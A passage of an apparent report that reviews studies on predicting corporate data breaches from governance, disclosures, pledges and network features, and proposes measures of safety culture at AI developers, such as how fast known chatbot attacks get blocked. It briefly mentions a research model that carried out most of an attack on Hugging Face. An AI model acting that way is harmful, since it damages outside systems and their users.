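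AI developers also cannot rely on an old survey for long. A nuclear plant's reactor changes little from one year to the next, so its 2010 survey score still describes the organisation that runs it in 2011. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in a year and give the new one access to tools the old one lacked. A quarterly survey with the same questions each time would be more useful.

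A long period without a disaster is even less reassuring in AI than in these industries. An airline can draw on experience from millions of completed flights in similar aircraft, but a developer that releases a much more capable agent has very little experience with that agent, even if its chatbots have run for years without serious trouble.

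## Governance, disclosure and pledges as predictors of corporate data breaches and violations

Staff surveys need a company's permission, but researchers have also studied features that outsiders can see, such as job titles, documents and promises. They mostly tested whether these features predicted data breaches at ordinary companies. A data breach is a useful comparison for an AI incident because it is fairly rare, often hurts people outside the company, and becomes public only if somebody notices and reports it. In these studies, job titles, documents and promises predicted breaches weakly, and sometimes in the opposite direction to the one expected. Faults that outsiders could see on a company's network predicted breaches much better.

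### Technology executives

Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang found in *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches* that companies with an IT executive on the top management team were less likely to have a breach. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a head of safety on the top management team. Kwon's *Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets* (2010) details what appears to be an earlier version of the study.

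The sample was 1,462 listed US companies. Kwon searched news sources from 2003 to 2008 and found 232 breaches at such companies. Kwon counted a company as having an IT executive if one appeared in a database of the pay of each company's top five to nine executives, and 283 companies met this definition. Kwon compared how often companies with and without such an executive in one year had a breach in the next, adjusting for profitability and for how heavily their industry used IT.

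The coefficient on having an IT executive was −0.37, which corresponds to about 31% lower odds of a breach (e^−0.37 = 0.69). The standard error was 0.215, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% lower odds to 5% higher, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level.

Kwon found a clearer relationship with weaknesses in companies' IT controls. The odds of such a weakness were about 52% lower at companies with an IT executive. External auditors evaluate these controls, so this result doesn't depend on press coverage, but it concerns flaws that could lead to harm rather than harm itself.

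Kwon didn't adjust for company size, which is the main problem with the breach result. A large company has more data to steal and gets more attention from journalists, and its size may also affect whether an IT executive is among its best-paid managers. The bias could go in either direction. The measure of involvement is also crude, since a company with an excellent security chief who ranks tenth in pay counts as having no involvement.

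Kwon also studied turnover, which is relevant because many safety researchers have left AI developers. Companies with unusually high turnover among IT executives had more breaches the next year. The odds of a breach were three to five times as high when the IT post had two holders for every one in other top posts as when the ratio was one to one.

That estimate is hard to believe, because the same models give implausibly large effects for pay. They imply that if the gap in bonuses and shares between IT executives and their colleagues moved in the IT executives' favour by a tenth of the IT executives' pay, the odds of a breach would fall by a factor of more than 100. The models have probably fitted quirks of a small sample. An IT executive may also leave because the systems are already in a bad state, in which case the departure is a warning sign of a breach but not a cause.

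*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found fewer breaches from 2005 to 2017 at companies whose chief executive had IT expertise. Such executives may prevent breaches, or careful companies may be more likely to hire them. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (2026) suggests that the effect may depend on company size, because large companies have more resources but also more bureaucracy and resistance to change.

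### Technology committees

In *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2018) compared companies with and without a board committee that oversees technology, using breaches reported from 2005 to 2014. Companies with a committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. Recently formed committees and attacks from outside accounted for most of the difference, and companies with older committees were less likely to be breached.

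Companies with technology committees report more breaches, but Higgs and colleagues see a committee as a signal that the company can detect breaches and respond to them, rather than as a cause of them. Xu, Liu and Li (2023) provide some support in *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, where they found that companies with technology committees identified breaches faster. However, they had not yet ruled out that companies with committees differ in other ways.

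Better detection could also explain why the excess fades. For example, attackers might break into a company once every three years without anyone noticing. If a new committee orders a search that uncovers three old break-ins, the company discloses all three in the committee's first year and then reports one breach every three years. The committee would appear to cause a burst of breaches and then end it, although the rate of break-ins never changed.

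But the pattern would look much the same if companies set up committees because they had just been breached or knew they were a target. Researchers could separate these explanations by recording when each break-in began as well as when the company reported it. If better detection explains the pattern, many of the breaches reported in a committee's first year should have begun before the committee existed.

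Safety committees at AI developers present the same difficulty. A developer that creates one after a scandal may report more incidents in the following year than a competitor with no committee. Anyone comparing developers should record how old each committee is and leave out its first year or two, or at least analyse that period separately.

### The wording of risk warnings

US listed companies describe their main risks in their annual reports. The retailer Kohl's, for example, warned in its report for 2006 that its systems might be vulnerable to security breaches. A company may write such a warning to show investors that it has taken precautions, or to protect itself from lawsuits if a breach occurs. Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009), in *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, tested whether the wording of the warnings can be used to tell these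 two kinds of company apart.

The researchers found 62 companies with breaches in the news between 1997 and 2008 and chose 62 others at random. They used the last annual report before each breach for the breached companies and a report from a random year for the others. This gave them 77 security warnings, 43 from breached companies and 34 from the rest. Software sorted the warnings into four clusters by vocabulary, and a simple decision tree used the clusters to classify each warning as coming before a breach or not.

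The decision tree was right about 77% of the time, compared with 56% for always guessing "breach". Warnings with words for actions, such as "prevent" and "implement", came mostly from companies that were not breached, while those made up of general nouns, such as "disaster" and "interruption", came mostly from companies that were.

Companies that have acted on security may plausibly find it easier to describe what they did, but the evidence is thin. The 77% comes from a table of 62 warnings, the same number used to build the tree. In the paper's one full example, the tree correctly classified 12 of 15 other warnings (80%), but with so few warnings the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. Wang, Rees and Kannan also chose the number of clusters that gave the fewest errors, which tends to make a method look more accurate than it is.

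Investors apparently didn't take the wording of the warnings into account before a breach. When the reports came out, share prices were no lower at companies whose warnings lacked action words. After a breach, those companies' shares did about 4 percentage points worse over three days than those of breached companies that had used action words, although this result is based on only 26 cases.

If the finding holds for AI, readers of a system card should look for statements about what the developer did, such as "we removed this tool after the March test", and give little weight to a general list of dangers. This would stop working once developers learned to word their system cards that way.

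### When everyone discloses

In Wang, Rees and Kannan's data, companies that gave no security warning resembled the safer group. The lack of a warning was informative because companies had some choice about what to disclose, and those with little to worry about often did not mention security.

In October 2011, staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, published guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks and incidents. The guidance covered companies' risk warnings, their discussion of results and their accounts, according to Deloitte's *In the Spirit of Full Cybersecurity Disclosure*. Many companies then added security warnings to their reports, according to Stark (2018).

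Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that before the guidance, the presence of a security warning was related to later reported incidents, but afterwards the relationship was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that the guidance may have encouraged companies to warn about security regardless of their risk.

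This can happen without any change in security. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 companies have a 10% chance of a breach each year, and the other 800 have a 2% chance.

| | Before the guidance | After the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk companies that give a warning | 80% | 98% |
| Low-risk companies that give a warning | 20% | 95% |
| Breach rate among companies with a warning | 6.0% | 3.6% |
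| Breach rate among companies without one | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Number of companies without a warning | 680 | 44 |

Before the guidance, a company with a warning is 2.4 times as likely to be breached as one without. Afterwards it is only 1.3 times as likely, because most warnings now come from low-risk companies.

After the guidance, only 44 companies in the example have no warning, and together they average about one breach a year. With so few breaches, a study could easily find no significant relationship even if one still existed. Still, the relationship in this example does become much weaker.

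Li and colleagues found that the length of the warnings was also related to later incidents, so the text contained some information. But nearly eight years after the guidance, freewritings.law's *Market Trends 2018 19 Cybersecurity Related Disclosures* (2019) still described most cybersecurity disclosures as quite general, though a growing number of companies were giving more specific ones.

The same problem arises with system cards once a law requires every developer to publish one. While cards are voluntary, publishing one may indicate that a developer is unusually careful or has customers who insist on it, and either could help a forecast. Under a legal requirement, careless developers will publish cards too, so whether a card exists will have almost no predictive value. An insurer that gave a discount for having a card would then be giving it to every developer.

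Any correlation that researchers measure while disclosure is voluntary will therefore be a poor guide to the years after the law takes effect. Researchers would then need to measure something that still varies, such as how many days after release the card appeared, whether it covers the version people use, and whether outsiders can reproduce its test results.

Disclosure can also become routine without a rule that specifically requires it. Allmendinger and colleagues report that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, although the SEC had declined to adopt AI-specific rules.

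### Mines

A disclosure rule can make companies safer even if the disclosures stop showing which companies are safe. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in their financial reports. The study, by Christensen and colleagues (2017), compared mines whose owners file reports with the SEC to mines whose owners don't, which helps separate the effect of the rule from any general improvement in mine safety.

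The rule put safety records that were already public into a document that investors and senior managers read. Managers may have cared more about safety violations once these appeared next to the profits. Christensen and colleagues found that official citations for violations fell too. Mines can hide injuries more easily than violations an inspector has already found, so the drop in citations is some evidence that safety really improved. Productivity also fell, which suggests that mines gave up some output to become safer.

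The comparison would mislead if mines owned by listed companies had been improving faster for some other reason. It is still better evidence of cause than most of the breach studies, because a law determined which companies had to disclose, whereas companies in the breach studies chose whether to hire an IT executive or form a committee.

The mine owners had to publish records of violations at particular mines, many of them written by government inspectors, whereas a typical system card mostly contains a developer's own description of its tests and safeguards. A closer equivalent to the mine records would be a yearly table of incidents, hours of use and unresolved safety findings in the developer's financial report, with the figures checked by an outside body.

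### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The executives who signed it pledged to serve customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal found that the signatories' companies had broken environmental and labour rules more often than others in the same industries and had paid more in penalties.

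This doesn't mean that signing made any company behave worse. A company with a poor record may have more reason to sign, because it wants a better reputation. The signatories' companies are also very large, and with more factories and workers they have more opportunities to break rules and probably get more inspections. Comparing companies within an industry removes only part of this difference. To find out what effect signing had, researchers would have to check whether violations at the signatories' companies fell afterwards relative to those at similar companies.

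However, someone who used the signatures to pick the more law-abiding companies would have done worse than chance. The statement was also vague, with no targets or deadlines, so companies could sign it without changing anything. Some AI developers' pledges are more specific, but we should not assume that a developer that signs a general statement about responsible AI will have fewer incidents.

### Forecasting breaches from outside

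Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, ignored what companies said and examined their networks. Their 2015 study used 258 features that anyone with the right data could observe without the organisation's help:

| Type of feature | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mismanagement | 5 | The share of systems with a particular fault |
| Daily malicious activity | 180 | Addresses on blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning, on each of 60 days |
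| Patterns in that activity | 72 | How bad it gets, how long bad periods last and how often they return |
| Size | 1 | The number of internet addresses |

The five faults include a website certificate that browsers don't trust and a mail server that lets strangers send messages through it. Such faults suggest that nobody is checking, though they don't necessarily let an attacker in. The blacklists show when an organisation's computers are sending spam or probing other networks, often because someone has already infected them.

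Liu and colleagues tried to predict more than 1,000 reported incidents from August 2013 to December 2014, many of them attacks on websites. They trained a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the earlier half of the incidents, then tested it on the later half and on organisations with no reported incident. For each victim, they used malicious activity from before the month of the incident, so the test measured forecasting.

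The random forest flagged 90% of the later victims and 10% of the other organisations. With a stricter setting on the combined data, it flagged 88% and 4%. Accuracy was similar when Liu and colleagues forecast up to a year ahead instead of a month.

The paper also gives an overall accuracy of 90%, which Liu and colleagues explain is nearly useless because far fewer than 1% of organisations had a reported incident. A program that labelled every organisation safe would be more than 99% accurate without identifying any victims. The two error rates are more informative, but a buyer or insurer also needs to know what share of the flagged organisations will have an incident. The last column below gives that share, assuming that one in every 100 organisations overall has an incident.

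| Basis of the forecast | Victims flagged | Others flagged | Flagged organisations that become victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of risk warnings | 80% | 26% | 3% |
| Network features | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Network features, stricter setting | 88% | 4% | 18% |

Even with the good forecast, most flagged organisations don't have an incident. That is acceptable if the response is minor, such as a closer inspection, but banning a supplier on this basis would be unfair. The forecast is more useful for ruling organisations out. At the 90% and 10% rates, an organisation it doesn't flag has about a one-in-900 chance of an incident.

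The comparison between the rows is rough because the studies cover different organisations and kinds of incident. It may also overstate how well wording predicts incidents, because those error rates come from a table the size of the training set, while the network forecast was tested on later incidents. Knowing whether a company has an IT executive, as in Kwon's study, would improve prediction even less. If 1 in 100 companies without such an executive has a breach, Kwon's estimate implies a rate of about 0.7 in 100 for companies with one.

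Liu and colleagues' result probably overstates how well incidents can be predicted. They drew the organisations without incidents at random from almost three million holders of internet addresses, many of which must be obscure. The victims had websites worth attacking and were prominent enough for someone to report the attack. The random forest may partly have separated prominent organisations from obscure ones. A harder test would compare victims with organisations of similar size in the same industry.

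Hosting companies could add to this bias. When hackers defaced the website of the city of Mansfield, Ohio, Liu and colleagues counted the network of Linode, the site's hosting company, as the victim. A network with thousands of customers will tend to have both more blacklisted addresses and more incidents, however well it is managed. Liu and colleagues limited this effect by counting each network only once.

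The one-month forecast also used malicious activity measured at different times for the two groups, so a general rise in spam could have helped the random forest tell the groups apart. The year-ahead test used the same two months for both groups and the forecast still worked, so timing is unlikely to explain the result.

The researchers also had an interest in the method's success, since two of them were affiliated with a company, QuadMetrics, and they recommend the method for choosing suppliers and pricing insurance. They report that an example threshold would have caught four of the five biggest breaches of 2014 and narrowly missed the fifth, at the retailer Target. The score used for JP Morgan was that of a hosting supplier, not the bank itself. These five famous cases are a much weaker test of the method than the hundreds of later incidents.

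The finding most relevant to safety culture is that patterns in malicious activity, such as how long it took to clean up an infection, predicted incidents better by themselves than any other group of features. The five faults were the worst predictors by themselves but added a lot when combined with the other features. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and procedures change more slowly than threats do, so past responses are a good guide to future ones. If so, the forest was predicting incidents partly from the effects of something like culture. An organisation that repeatedly takes three weeks to remove an infection has shown how it ranks security against other work, even if its annual report describes different priorities.

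### What to measure at AI developers

These studies suggest giving less weight to whether a developer has a safety committee, a system card or a pledge, and more to how quickly and thoroughly it deals with known faults. Outsiders can already measure some of this. For example, testers could try the same 50 publicly known attacks on two chatbots every day after launch. If 10 attacks work on each chatbot on the first day, the developers would score the same on a single test that day. But if developer A blocks those attacks after 3 days and developer B after 30, A's users are exposed for 30 attack-days and B's for 300.

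Testers should also check whether old faults return when a new model comes out, because the network study found that recurring problems helped predict breaches. They would need to vary the attacks, because a developer can block one particular prompt without fixing the underlying weakness, whereas a company that replaces a bad certificate has fixed the fault.

Trout and colleagues similarly recommend that insurers ask about a company's governance and safeguards, and that they also run or require performance tests and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Insurers would use the test scores to help set premiums. Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too fast for records of past losses to stay useful, and they compare the tests to those in which companies hire hackers to attack their networks. It is not yet known whether the scores predict insurance claims,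 but insurers could find out by keeping the scores and comparing them with later claims.

The network study used 258 features, which is too many to fit to nine developers. Researchers should instead choose two or three before they see the results, such as the median time to fix a reported fault and the share of old attacks that still work on a new model. They could then track these for every major release, adjusting for how much each model is used.

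Outside tests would also miss problems in systems the public can't reach, such as the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. For those systems, an auditor with access to the developer's logs could measure how long security alerts stay open, how many agent tests run without monitoring, and how often staff stop a test when an alert turns out to be serious. The auditor could also record how often the safety committee delayed a launch and whether the developer fixed the faults the committee found before release.
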